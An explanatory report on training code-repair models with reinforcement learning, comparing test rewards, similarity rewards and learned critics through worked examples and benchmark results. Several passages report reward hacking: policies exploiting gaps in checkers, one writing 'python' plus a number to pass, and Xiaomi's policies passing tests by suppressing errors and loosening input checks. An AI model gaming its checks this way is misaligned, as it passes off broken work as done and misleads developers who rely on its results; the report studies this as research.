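# Learned critics and rule-based rewards in reinforcement learning for code repair

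## How a model is trained to repair code

Automated program repair is the use of software to fix bugs in programs. Large language models now do much of this work, and reinforcement learning has become a standard way to make them better at it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a numerical reward for the attempt. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of attempts that received higher rewards. The model being trained is called the policy, the change it proposes is a patch, and one complete attempt at fixing a bug is a rollout.

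The reward can be rule-based, coming from a fixed procedure with no learned judgement, such as running the program's tests. It can also come from a learned critic, a second model that reads the patch and judges it. Researchers disagree about when each works better, and many combine the two. To understand the disagreement, readers need to know what a repair task looks like, how a reward changes the policy, and what happens when the reward is wrong.

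### From bug report to patch

Most repair tasks come from the history of open-source projects on GitHub. A user files an issue that describes a bug, and a developer later submits a pull request, a set of code changes that fixes the bug and often adds tests. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned this history into a benchmark. The team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that developers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed test files. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and kept only the candidates with at least one test that went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

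The policy receives the text of the issue and the codebase as it stood before the fix. In SWE-bench, the issue text averages 195 words and the codebase 438,000 lines, while the reference patch, the fix that the developers merged, edits an average of 33 lines in 1.7 files. Much of the work is therefore finding the code to change. At each step, the policy can search the repository, open or edit a file, or run a command. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) allows up to 40 steps in a training rollout.

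When the policy submits its patch, a script applies it to the codebase and runs two groups of tests that are hidden from the policy. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass once the reference patch is applied, so they check whether the bug is gone. The pass-to-pass tests pass before and after the reference patch, so they check whether the new patch has broken anything else. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

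Many results in this field are scores on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench. The usual score is the resolve rate, the share of tasks for which the submitted patch passes all the tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the original tasks, with three developers to each task. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three saw a severe problem. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issue texts and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. In one case the issue reported that a `copy` argument had no effect, but the test required a deprecation warning whose exact wording the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not read. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page counts only the 484 tasks that its staff could validate on their own machines, so scores from different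 sources may cover slightly different tasks.

Training uses separate collections built in much the same way, such as SWE-Gym, which has 2,438 tasks. A task is included in any such collection if the reference patch passes the tests and the original code fails them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* that this check shows a reward of 1 is attainable, but does not show that every correct patch would receive it, or that only correct patches would.

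### An example bug

Suppose a program reads a setting with `config["timeout"]`. If the configuration has no entry of that name, Python raises an error and the program crashes. The intended default is 30. Three candidate patches replace the faulty expression:

| Patch | New code | Value when the key is missing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (reference) | `config.get("timeout", 30)` | 30 | correct |
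| B | `config["timeout"] if "timeout" in config else 30` | 30 | correct |
| C | `config.get("timeout", 0)` | 0 | wrong |

Patches A and B share little text but behave identically on an ordinary Python dictionary. Patch C differs from A by one character and stops the crash, so a test that checks only for the crash would let it through.

### One training step with numbers

The usual training method for this work is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The policy makes several rollouts on the same bug, and each one's reward counts only in comparison with the others. The result of the comparison is the rollout's advantage:

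advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Take a group of four rollouts of which one passes the tests. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 once and 0.0625 three times, which average 0.1875, and the square root of that is a standard deviation of 0.433. The passing rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. (Some programs divide by three instead of four when they average the squares. The advantages are then +1.5 and −0.5.)

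Training now raises the probability of what the policy wrote in the passing rollout and lowers the probability of what it wrote in the other three. These changes are proportional to the advantages, with a limit on how far one step may move the policy. Cao and He (2026) observe in *ExecuCritic* that every token (word fragment) of a long patch gets the same credit, even though a single missing import may have caused the failure.

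If all four rollouts fail or all four pass, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the computing time used. Such groups are common. A policy that solves a given bug one time in ten will fail every attempt in 66% of groups of four and 43% of groups of eight. Larger groups help somewhat. In *SWE-growth* (2026), the share of groups with mixed results rose from 49.4% to 55.3% when the group size went from four to eight. In three GRPO runs on SWE-Gym tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that rewards differed within 2,365 of 3,840 groups (62%).

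Several projects use a variant that compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. Wu and colleagues describe a version that also skips the division by the standard deviation. In the example group, it would give one rollout +1 and the other three −0.33 each. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every rollout still gets zero. *FC-SWE* (2026) uses a similar baseline.

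### When the reward is wrong

The reward can reject a correct patch (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). Zhang and colleagues give examples of both from SWE-Gym. In a task from the data-versioning tool DVC, the test relies on a private method and a private flag that do not appear in the issue, so a correct fix without them fails. In a task from the data-analysis library pandas, a patch passes every original test although it ignores one of the function's arguments.

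They used two language models to look for such errors and counted an error only if running code reproduced it. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had a test that rejected a correct patch. Of 1,854 distinct patches that passed the tests on a cleaned set of tasks, 26.1% were wrong. Both figures rest partly on the models' judgement of what an issue asks for, and people who checked samples did not always agree with the models. Of 15 supposed false positives, one annotator confirmed 10 and the other confirmed 12.

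The effect of a false negative on training depends on the other patches in its group. If the tests reject every reasonable patch, all rewards are 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group. This is common: 74% of the tasks that the untrained policy never solved had a faulty test of this kind, against 20% of those it sometimes solved. False negatives do their damage in the tasks that the policy sometimes solves. If a test accepts patch A and rejects an equally valid patch B, then B gets the same advantage of −0.58 as a patch that still crashes, and the policy learns to avoid a valid repair. A false positive gets an advantage of +1.73 when every other patch in its group fails.

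A short formula gives the average effect. Let z be 1 for a correct patch and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the reward accepts correct patches at rate b and wrong ones at rate a, so that the false negative rate is 1 − b and the false positive rate is a. The expected reward is then b when z is 1 and a when z is 0, and one line covers both cases:

expected reward = a + (b − a)z

Correct patches earn an average reward of b, and wrong patches earn an average of a. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward. Because a is part of every rollout's expected reward, it cancels, leaving b − a times the difference between the rollout's correctness and the group's average correctness. A perfect reward has b = 1 and a = 0, so the factor b − a is 1. With b = 0.8 and a = 0.3, the factor is 0.5, and the useful signal is half as large as with a perfect reward. The derivation holds whether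 the reward comes from a test suite or a model that answers yes or no.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, gives the same formula and notes that GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds another factor. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with this division, the average advantage of correct patches exceeds that of wrong ones by (b − a) divided by the standard deviation of the noisy reward. For a policy that is right a quarter of the time, a perfect reward gives a gap of 1 / 0.433 = 2.31. The noisy reward accepts 42.5% of this policy's patches and has a standard deviation of 0.494, so the gap is 1.01, or 44% of the value with a perfect reward.

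Rad and colleagues conclude from this that noise mostly slows training. At b − a = 0.5, the policy needs roughly twice as many steps to reach the same point. At zero it drifts, and below zero it learns to write wrong answers. Their experiments on short Python programming problems with artificially flipped rewards showed the predicted reversal at zero. Noise does lower the score, though, when the compute budget is too small to allow the extra steps. Gupta and Joshi report from the same experiments that at b − a = 0.3 the score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. False positives therefore seem to do more harm than the formula implies.

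*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) proposes correcting the bias by subtracting a from each reward and dividing by b − a, where a is the share of wrong patches that get accepted and b is the share of correct patches that do. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.8, an accepted patch would score 1.4 and a rejected one −0.6, which averages to 1 for correct patches and 0 for wrong ones. The correction requires knowing both rates, which are hard to obtain for repair tasks. The 26.1% from SWE-Gym is the share of accepted patches that are wrong, which can differ widely from a. With the same a and b and a policy that is right a quarter of the time, 53% of the accepted patches would be wrong.

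### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

All of this holds only if the errors do not depend on anything the policy can change. A false positive rate of 0.3 in the formula means that each wrong patch has a 30% chance of acceptance, regardless of its content. With a real test suite, the errors depend on the patch. A suite that never checks the default value always accepts patch C and always rejects a patch that still crashes, so the rate a is the share of wrong patches that resemble C. Because C receives full reward, training makes it more frequent, a rises towards 1, and the signal that separates right patches from wrong ones shrinks.

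Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this with sums of decimal numbers, where they could plant errors in an otherwise perfect checker. Random errors slowed learning but left the final result about the same. Rejecting correct answers in one particular format had the same effect, because the model learned to avoid that format. When the checker accepted any answer close to the right one, nearly every wrong answer was close enough to pass by about step 50, so almost all rollouts earned the reward and learning stalled. The worst case was a checker that accepted any output containing the word "python". The model began to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker, according to Gupta and Joshi.

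The error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes, and a collapse could follow from a very low one. The models were small and the task was arithmetic, so the percentages do not carry over to code repair, but the mechanism requires only a wrong output that the policy can produce reliably and that the reward accepts. Earning a high reward this way without doing the intended task is called reward hacking. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows mathematically that what a developer can observe during such training is in general not enough to detect the accepted errors, so someone has to check a sample of the outputs by other means.

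### Three meanings of "critic"

The word "critic" has three easily confused uses in this literature. The oldest comes from actor-critic algorithms, in which the actor is the policy and the critic is a model that estimates how much reward an unfinished attempt will earn. Training compares the actual reward with this estimate, which serves as a baseline and not as a judgment of the patch. GRPO uses the group mean as the baseline instead, so *FC-SWE* and other papers call it "critic-free". The label can mislead, because a GRPO run is still critic-free in this sense when all its rewards come from a learned judge.

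In a second sense, a critic is a model that reads a patch and writes comments on it, which the coding model uses to revise the patch. Cao and He note that most systems of this type prompt a model to act as the reviewer, without training it to agree with the test results.

The third kind of critic gives a patch a score that serves as all or part of the reward. The dispute covered in this report is about this kind. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, classes such models as learned evaluators. It distinguishes their scores from rewards that come from tools such as compilers and tests, and from rewards that measure similarity to a reference. Other papers call these models reward models, judges or execution-free verifiers.

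One model can fill more than one of these roles. Cao and He trained a critic that writes a short diagnosis of a patch, then a verdict of pass or fail. The probability it assigns to "pass" is its score. During training, the score contributes to the GRPO advantage, with a weight that depends on how well the critic's ranking of the group agrees with the tests. After training, the coding model receives the diagnosis of a failed patch as advice for another try.

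## The case for tests and other fixed rules

A bug is a fault in how a program behaves, and developers who favour rule-based rewards argue that running the program gives the best evidence about its behaviour. Running a test shows what the patched code does, whereas a critic that only reads the patch has to predict it. In the timeout example, such a critic has to identify 30 as the correct default, and it may miss the 0 in patch C. A test that loads a configuration without the key and checks that the result is 30 fails on patch C every time.

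A test result is also easy to check. Anyone with the same code and environment can repeat the run, get the same result and see which assertion failed. If the assertion is wrong, an engineer can change that line and leave the rest of the suite alone. A critic's score comes from millions or billions of learned weights, so when it is wrong there is no single line to fix. Masud and colleagues similarly describe rewards from tools as deterministic and independent of any model, and warn that learned evaluators may drift as models change.

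The policy can also exploit errors in a learned critic. Over a long training run, it will write patches unlike any in the critic's training data, and some of them will get undeserved high scores. Policies learn to exploit gaps in tests too, but a person can read a test, find the gap and close it.

### Compile checks, test runs and similarity scores

The simplest fixed rule is a compile check. A script applies the patch to a clean copy of the code and passes the changed files to a compiler or, for Python, a parser. The patch fails if it does not apply or if the code contains a syntax error. An empty patch passes, so the check can serve as a filter or a small penalty but not as the whole reward. It catches few errors in Python, because a misspelled variable name causes an error only when the program reaches that line.

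For a test reward, the script also runs the tests, in a container that holds the project and its dependencies. The reward is usually all-or-nothing. Rewarding the share of tests passed would give credit for partial success, but it would also reward an empty patch. If 2 tests check for the bug and 98 check that nothing else has broken, an empty patch would earn 0.98.

A similarity reward needs no running program, only the text of the patch and of the reference patch. SequenceMatcher, a tool in Python's standard library, finds the longest stretch of characters that two texts share, then repeats the search on either side of it. Its score is:

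similarity = 2 × matching characters / total characters in both texts

Identical texts score 1, and texts with nothing in common score 0. For the replacement expressions in the timeout example, with patch A as the reference, the three rules give these results:

| Patch | Compile check | Test that expects 30 | Similarity to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (reference) | pass | pass | 1.00 |
| B (correct) | pass | pass | 0.49 |
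| C (wrong) | pass | fail | 0.98 |

Patch C shares 24 characters with patch A, for a similarity score of 48/49. Patch B shares 18, for a score of 36/73. The score therefore ranks C, which is wrong, far above B, which is correct. The argument that fixed rules observe behaviour applies only to rules that run the code. The other arguments for fixed rules also apply to a similarity reward, because the same two texts always get the same score, anyone can recompute it, and it has no learned weights.

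### SWE-RL: a similarity reward on real repositories

Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) describe *SWE-RL* as the first large-scale use of reinforcement learning on real software projects. The team, mostly at Meta, based its reward on similarity because running real projects' tests is expensive and few environments can run them successfully.

They gathered the record of public GitHub activity from January 2015 to August 2024 and cloned 4.6 million repositories, leaving out those that SWE-bench uses. They then grouped each merged pull request with its issues, comments and code, which gave 24 million examples. Removing pull requests that were empty, enormous, written by bots, or limited to changes like new version numbers left about 11 million. For reinforcement learning, they selected pull requests that had a linked issue describing a bug and that changed program files.

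Early versions of the data included only the files that the developers had changed, and the model learned to edit every file it saw. The team therefore used another language model to identify related but unchanged files, and added them to the data.

The training task is narrower than the one in SWE-bench. The policy receives the issue and the full text of the relevant files, and it writes its edits in a single response. It cannot search the repository or run anything. The reward is:

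reward = −1, if the output does not follow the required format

reward = similarity(patch, reference patch), otherwise

The similarity function is SequenceMatcher, so a well-formed patch receives a reward between 0 and 1. A malformed answer receives −1, which is below the reward for any well-formed patch. Suppose a group of four rollouts receives −1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −1.62, +0.07, +0.49 and +1.06. Even the patch that scored 0.2, which barely resembles the reference, gets a slightly positive advantage because the malformed answer lowers the mean. Once the policy has learned the format, the rollouts' rewards differ only by similarity.

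Meta trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct this way for 1,600 steps, with 32 bugs per step and 16 rollouts per bug. None of these roughly 819,000 rollouts required a test run.

Wei and colleagues also trained a variant with an all-or-nothing reward, which was 1 if the patch matched the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. Both variants learned the format about equally well, but the graded reward produced better repairs. The average all-or-nothing reward was still close to zero when training ended, because a real bug can be fixed in many ways and the policy almost never reproduced the reference exactly. A group of well-formed patches with no exact match therefore gave the policy nothing to learn from, whereas the graded reward still ranked them by their similarity to the reference.

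To measure repair ability alone, the team gave each model the files that needed changing and took one patch from it for each bug in SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-RL model fixed 34.8% of the bugs and the original Llama model fixed 5.4%. Much of that gap comes from formatting, since only 12.2% of the original model's answers followed the required format. A Llama model trained to imitate worked examples built from the same pull requests is a more informative comparison. It followed the format slightly more often than the SWE-RL model and fixed 29.6% of the bugs. Its training also included general coding and conversation data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.

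The headline result, 41.0% on SWE-bench Verified, required the model to write 500 patches per bug. With 20 patches per bug, the score was 33.6%. A script ran the patches against the project's existing tests and up to 30 tests written by the model, then submitted the highest-ranked patch. Similarity was therefore used to train the model, while test results were used to choose its final answer. In February 2025, the 41.0% score was the best that the team knew of for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. Much larger models had already scored higher in the same comparison, with DeepSeek-R1 at 49.2% and the best configuration of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 53.0%.

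### Training on test results

Some of the same Meta researchers had already trained models on test results, in a setting where tests are easy to run. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used competitive programming problems, whose solutions are short, self-contained programs. The policy writes a program, and a script runs it on a public set of tests. If any test fails, the policy receives the error messages and tries again, with up to three attempts in all. The final program must also pass a private set of tests that is never shown to the policy. The reward is +1 if the program passes every test and −1 if it fails any, with a penalty of 0.2 for a response without valid code. Keeping some tests private stops the policy from copying the expected outputs out of the error messages.

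Training raised the 70-billion-parameter model's success rate from 27.5% to 40.1% on problems held back for evaluation. Most of the gain came from better use of the test output. When the model wrote three independent programs without feedback, training raised its score only from 26.2% to 30.3%. The trained models also corrected far fewer of their mistakes when the researchers replaced the feedback with error messages from an unrelated problem. A test run can thus supply both the reward and information for the next attempt. The problems were programming puzzles, though, and did not require finding the faulty code in a large project.

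*Repair-R1* (Hu et al., 2025) applies test-based training to code repair. Masud and colleagues describe the method as combining rule-based rewards for generating tests, repairing the code and following the output format.

By 2026, developers were running tests on whole repositories during training. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) describes how NVIDIA trained an open model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time. The model works in a runnable copy of the project for up to 200 turns and receives a reward based on compilation and test results. For competitive programming, the team uses a strict pass-or-fail reward "to avoid potential reward hacking".

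The finished model resolves 50.2% of SWE-bench Verified. The same comparison lists two other open models, Nemotron-3-Super at 60.5% and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B at 69.2%. These newer models have surpassed SWE-RL's 41.0% without generating 500 patches per bug.

None of this shows what test rewards achieve alone. NVIDIA also ran a training stage in which a language model judged the patches. NVIDIA's model scored 50.8% after that stage and 50.2% when finished, so the published scores show no gain from the test-based stage. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the larger of two open Xiaomi models from 58.4% to 72.6% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long development tasks whose scores are not comparable with those on SWE-bench Verified. In that training, tests determine whether a solution counts as a success, but a model also grades the quality of the solutions.

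### DeepSeek's argument against neural reward models

The Chinese company DeepSeek used fixed rules to reward its reasoning model R1 on mathematics and programming problems. A script compared the final answer to each mathematics problem with the known one, and a compiler and a fixed set of tests checked the code. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company avoided neural reward models on these tasks because it had observed that they are "susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning", and because retraining them takes substantial computing power and complicates the training process.

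DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rule-based rewards alone for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. If a critic wrongly accepted one answer in 10,000, the policy would collect about 530 undeserved rewards over a run of that size, and more if it learned to produce such answers more often. The same arithmetic applies to gaps in a test suite, so the case for tests also relies on people being able to find and close them.

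DeepSeek first released the paper in January 2025. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that an updated version later passed peer review and appeared in *Nature*. The revised paper keeps the policy for mathematics, code and logic. For general requests, where no script can check the answer, DeepSeek used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training on the preference reward could lead to reward hacking. The paper covers only R1, so it does not show how DeepSeek trained its later models.

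The hacking that DeepSeek documents involved a model of human preferences rather than a critic trained to recognise correct patches. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) provides closer evidence, though from mathematics. On a fixed set of answers, model-based checkers were considerably more accurate than rule-based ones. But when they supplied the reward, the policy found patterns that they wrongly accepted, which inflated its rewards. The rule-based checkers had limitations too, which harmed training more as the policy grew stronger. A critic's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward, but a rule that works for a weak policy may also fail for a strong one.

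### A model judge with unstable verdicts

Xiaomi's team rejected a model judge for a different reason. *MiMo-V2.6* describes training on vulnerability reproduction, in which the policy receives a program with a known security bug and must construct an input that triggers it. The task is related to repair, but the policy never changes the program. The difficulty is telling the intended bug from others, since a large C or C++ project can crash in dozens of ways.

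The team considered having a language model judge whether an input triggered the right bug. Its verdicts on the same input varied between runs, so they concluded that it could not serve as a stable reward. They also rejected a common rule that accepts an input if it crashes the original program but not the patched one. An incomplete patch makes that rule reject correct inputs, and unrelated differences between the two versions can flip the result.

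Their solution uses the report that a memory-error detector produced for the original bug. A script extracts the type of error, such as a read beyond the end of a buffer, and the function in the project's own code where the crash occurred. An input earns the reward only if its crash matches both. The policy's task description comes from the same report, so it specifies exactly which crash the script will accept.

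Unstable verdicts are a less serious problem than exploitable ones, because a developer could reduce random errors by averaging several verdicts. But a developer has little reason to do this when a text comparison gives the same answer every time. Xiaomi uses model graders for open-ended professional tasks, where no such comparison exists, and compares repeated judgements to find ambiguous criteria.

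Making tests deterministic also takes work. For coding tasks that come with a reference patch, the team ran the tests eight times and required the same outcomes each time. They also had a coding agent attempt every task four times, and a second agent looked for rewards that conflicted with its own reading of the task. The team revised or removed tests that required something the specification did not mention. A model therefore helped find faulty tests before training, but the tests still determined which solutions passed.

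### What the position concedes

In their January 2026 survey, Masud and colleagues recommend execution as the primary reward for program repair, provided the patches can be tested. They recommend adding critics, preference signals or extra rules only to make the feedback denser or the training more stable. They give similar advice for issues in whole repositories, where they allow similarity and learned preferences as auxiliary signals. These recommendations summarise a literature in which most repair projects already used tests, so they are weaker evidence than a direct comparison of rewards would be.

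Many bugs do not come with tests that can be run. SWE-RL could draw on about 11 million pull requests because it ran no code, whereas SWE-Gym, whose tasks need working tests, is thousands of times smaller. In one of Yang and colleagues' collections, most repair tasks had no environment for running the code, so the team used a language model to score the patches. The problem is often worse for security bugs, where Masud and colleagues note that reliable signals from running the code are frequently weak or missing. Developers can write new tests or have a model write them, but building and running the tests costs money, and someone has to check that they test the right thing.

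Even with good tests, a pass-or-fail reward contains little information. A patch that fixes nine of ten failing cases gets the same 0 as one that does nothing. Yang and colleagues attempted each of their executable tasks 16 times before training, then discarded 90% of the tasks with no successes and every task with 16. This saves computing time on tasks where every attempt gets the same reward, but it also removes most of the hardest bugs from training.

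A test-based reward also gives every passing patch a 1, whether or not it is a small, careful fix. In trial runs without a model grader, Xiaomi found that its policies increasingly passed tests by suppressing errors, loosening input checks and adding code for cases nobody had asked about.

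## The case for learned critics

Xiaomi's policies passed their tests by suppressing errors and loosening checks, and a developer who read those patches would probably have noticed. On most software teams, a maintainer decides whether to merge a fix by reading it. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scalable Supervising Software Agents with Patch Reasoner* that a critic can do the same job. They point out that maintainers judge a patch by reasoning about the code, without writing a new test for every submission. The comparison is somewhat generous to the critic, since a maintainer has long experience of the project and can usually see the results of its existing tests, while a critic may see only the issue and the patch.

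A learned critic can also judge a patch by reading it when nobody has written a test. Xu and colleagues collected pull requests from Python projects with at least 500 stars on GitHub and kept about 365,000 that had a readable issue text and changed one to five files, all Python. Only 28% of these came with tests. For the rest, the project's existing tests may show that a patch breaks something, but no test came with the fix to show whether the bug is gone.

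A critic can also distinguish between attempts that all fail the tests. When all four rollouts on a hard bug fail, a critic might score the patches 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1 because the third edits the right function but mishandles a single case. GRPO turns these scores into advantages of −0.82, 0, +1.63 and −0.82, which move the policy towards the third patch. This helps only if the critic ranks wrong patches sensibly. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.01 would produce the same advantages, so tiny differences caused by noise would affect the policy just as strongly.

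### Learning to predict test results

Developers have mostly trained critics on test results. *Neural Program Repair with Execution-based Backpropagation* (2021) introduced an early example, RewardRepair. A second model scored each generated patch based on the results of compiling and running the patched program, and the score adjusted a training loss that otherwise compared only text.

*CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used a critic to divide the credit for a test result. Its model wrote whole programs for coding problems rather than repairing existing code. The reward was −1 for a program that did not compile, −0.6 for one that crashed, −0.3 for one that failed a test and +1 for one that passed every test. *CodeRL* then subtracted the reward of a baseline program, which the model wrote by always choosing its most probable next token.

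The critic was a smaller language model that read the problem and the program and predicted which of the four outcomes the tests would give. It also made a prediction at each token, and the probability it gave to the actual outcome became that token's weight. Suppose a program fails a test (−0.3) and the baseline program does not compile (−1), so the program's relative reward is +0.7. A token where the critic gives "failed test" a probability of 0.8 receives 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and a token where it gives 0.1 receives 0.07. The test results determine whether the program is rewarded or penalized, and the critic only adjusts the amount for each token.

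On the 5,000 test problems of the APPS benchmark, the model trained with the critic solved 2.20% at the first attempt. It solved 1.62% when trained with equal weight on every token, and 1.64% when the weights declined steadily from the first token to the last. These scores are very low by current standards, and the critic's advantage over equal weights is about 29 problems. But the model had solved 2.00% before reinforcement learning, so training with equal weights made it worse.

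*BOOSTAPR* applies a similar idea to program repair, using lines instead of tokens. One reward model scores the whole patch, and another shifts the reward towards the lines that seem to matter most. Both learn from the results of running code.

CodeRL still had to run the tests on every attempt. *RePair* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the tests during reinforcement learning with a critic that imitates them. One reason was that moving each program off the graphics processor, running it and sending the result back slowed training. The other was that the finished model would also have to fix programs it had no tests for, and it could still use the critic on those.

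The data came from programming contests, where people had revised their failed submissions until they passed. Zhao and colleagues ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: accepted programs, programs with the right answer in the wrong format, wrong answers and programs that exceeded the time or memory limit, programs that did not compile, and programs that crashed. Le and colleagues had instead ranked compile errors last. The critic therefore learns the researchers' choice of order along with the test results.

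For each problem, the team took nine programs and compared all 36 pairs. The critic gives each program a score, and its training loss for a pair is:

loss = −log σ(score of the better program − score of the worse program)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the better program scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13. If it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31. Minimizing the loss therefore trains the critic to score the better program higher. In reinforcement learning, the reward for a repair is the critic's score for the new program minus its score for the old one, with a penalty for moving too far from the original policy. A program that still fails can earn a positive reward if the critic scores it higher than the old one.

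The resulting 15-billion-parameter model fixed 44.3% of the faulty programs at the first attempt, compared with 46.4% for GPT-3.5 and 44.0% for Claude 2. When the team trained it on the same step-by-step repairs without the critic, it fixed only 20.4%. For a model that had learned to repair programs in a single step, the critic's reward raised the score only from 36.3% to 37.3%. The critic's training method also mattered, since a critic that learned to score each program separately led to 40.1%. Zhao and colleagues did not report a run with real test results as the reward, so the experiment does not show what was lost by using a critic to imitate those results.

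### Judging a whole attempt

A contest program is short enough for a critic to read in full. On a real project, an agent may take dozens of steps, and the final patch can be understood only alongside code elsewhere in the repository. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives its critic the whole trajectory: the issue, every command and its output, and every edit.

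"Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym" describes a critic made by fine-tuning a model with 32 billion parameters to answer "yes" or "no" to whether an attempt succeeded. The training data were 1,318 successful attempts and the same number of failures, produced by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the paper's own agent and labelled using SWE-Gym's tests. An attempt's score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", so probabilities of 0.6 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no" give a score of 0.75. The critic reads the agent's trajectory, which includes the output of any tests the agent ran for itself, so it does not judge by code alone.

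Pan and colleagues used the critic to choose among finished attempts rather than as a reward. Their agent resolved 20.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with a single attempt. With 16 attempts per task, at least one succeeded on 42.8% of tasks, and the attempt the critic scored highest succeeded on 32.0%. Selecting with the critic thus achieved about half of the possible gain over a single attempt.

The critic's performance depended heavily on whose attempts it was trained on. In a comparison with eight attempts per task, a critic trained on a mixture reached about 27%, while one trained only on attempts by GPT-4o and Claude levelled off at around 22%. Critics apparently do better when trained on the kind of work they will judge. This is harder to arrange in reinforcement learning, where the policy's attempts change during training.

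### R4P: judging four patches side by side

Xu and colleagues object that a critic trained on trajectories becomes tied to one agent's way of working. Their critic, R4P, takes only the issue and four candidate patches as input. It writes out its reasoning and then lists the patches it classifies as correct, which can be all four or none. The option of "none" is important for hard bugs because when all four patches are wrong, a critic that only ranks them will still put one first.

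To get training labels, the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt each SWE-Gym task six times and ran the tests on all 14,628 patches, of which about 30% passed. They combined the six patches for each task into different groups of four and balanced the mix of correct and incorrect patches, which left 7,599 groups. They then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct as the critic with GRPO. The critic's own reward was the share of the four patches it judged correctly, or 0 if its answer was not in the required form. In the timeout example, suppose the group contains patches A, B and C and a fourth patch that still crashes. If the critic accepts A, B and C, it is right about three of the four patches and earns 0.75.

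Xu and colleagues tested R4P on 1,340 patches that four other agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. Half of them passed the benchmark's tests. The comparison used general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025:

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| R4P | 72.2% | 63.3% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.7% | 56.6% | 34.6% |
| OpenAI o3 | 71.5% | 57.4% | 36.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.4% | 50.0% | 25.7% |
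| R4P's base model, four patches at a time | 61.9% | 44.5% | 18.5% |
| R4P's base model, one patch at a time | 55.9% | not given | not given |

Accuracy is the share of patches judged correctly. F1 combines the share of accepted patches that were correct with the share of correct patches that the critic accepted. Exact match is the share of groups in which all four verdicts were right. Gemini 2.5 Pro was slightly more accurate than R4P, but R4P scored higher on F1 and exact match. R4P judged 41.8% of the groups perfectly, compared with the 27% expected if its errors were independent. Its errors therefore cluster in certain groups, which means it handles some bugs well and others badly.

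When the tests define correctness, half the patches are correct, so the factor b − a from the noise formula equals twice the accuracy minus 1. This is 0.44 for R4P and 0.12 for its base model judging one patch at a time. By the reasoning of Rad and colleagues, training with a factor of 0.44 would take a little over twice as many steps as training with a perfect reward, if R4P's errors do not depend on anything the policy can learn to do.

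### Why comparison helps

Showing the base model four patches instead of one raised its accuracy from 55.9% to 61.9% before any training. A smaller 7-billion-parameter model improved by the same amount, from 54.0% to 60.0%. Xu and colleagues found that models that judge patches one at a time accept too many wrong ones. A critic has no reason to suspect a mistake in a patch that looks plausible on its own.

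Other patches can supply that reason. If a critic sees only patch C, `config.get("timeout", 0)`, it may accept it because the crash is gone. If it also sees patch A, which uses 30 instead of 0, it has to determine which default is right. Patches that edit different parts of the code also show the critic functions and files it would not otherwise see. R4P's accuracy approached 90% when the patches in a group were either very similar or very different. Comparison helps less when all four patches share the same mistake, because the differences between them will not reveal it.

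Judging patches in groups also made the critic easier to train. A critic that judges one patch can give only two answers, and guessing is right half the time on a balanced set. With four patches there are 16 possible answers, and the reward distinguishes a nearly correct answer from a completely wrong one. When the team used reinforcement learning to train a critic on single patches, training was unstable, and the critic at its best barely beat a model fine-tuned to give the verdict without reasoning. Training on groups was stable and accounts for R4P's rise from 61.9% to 72.2%.

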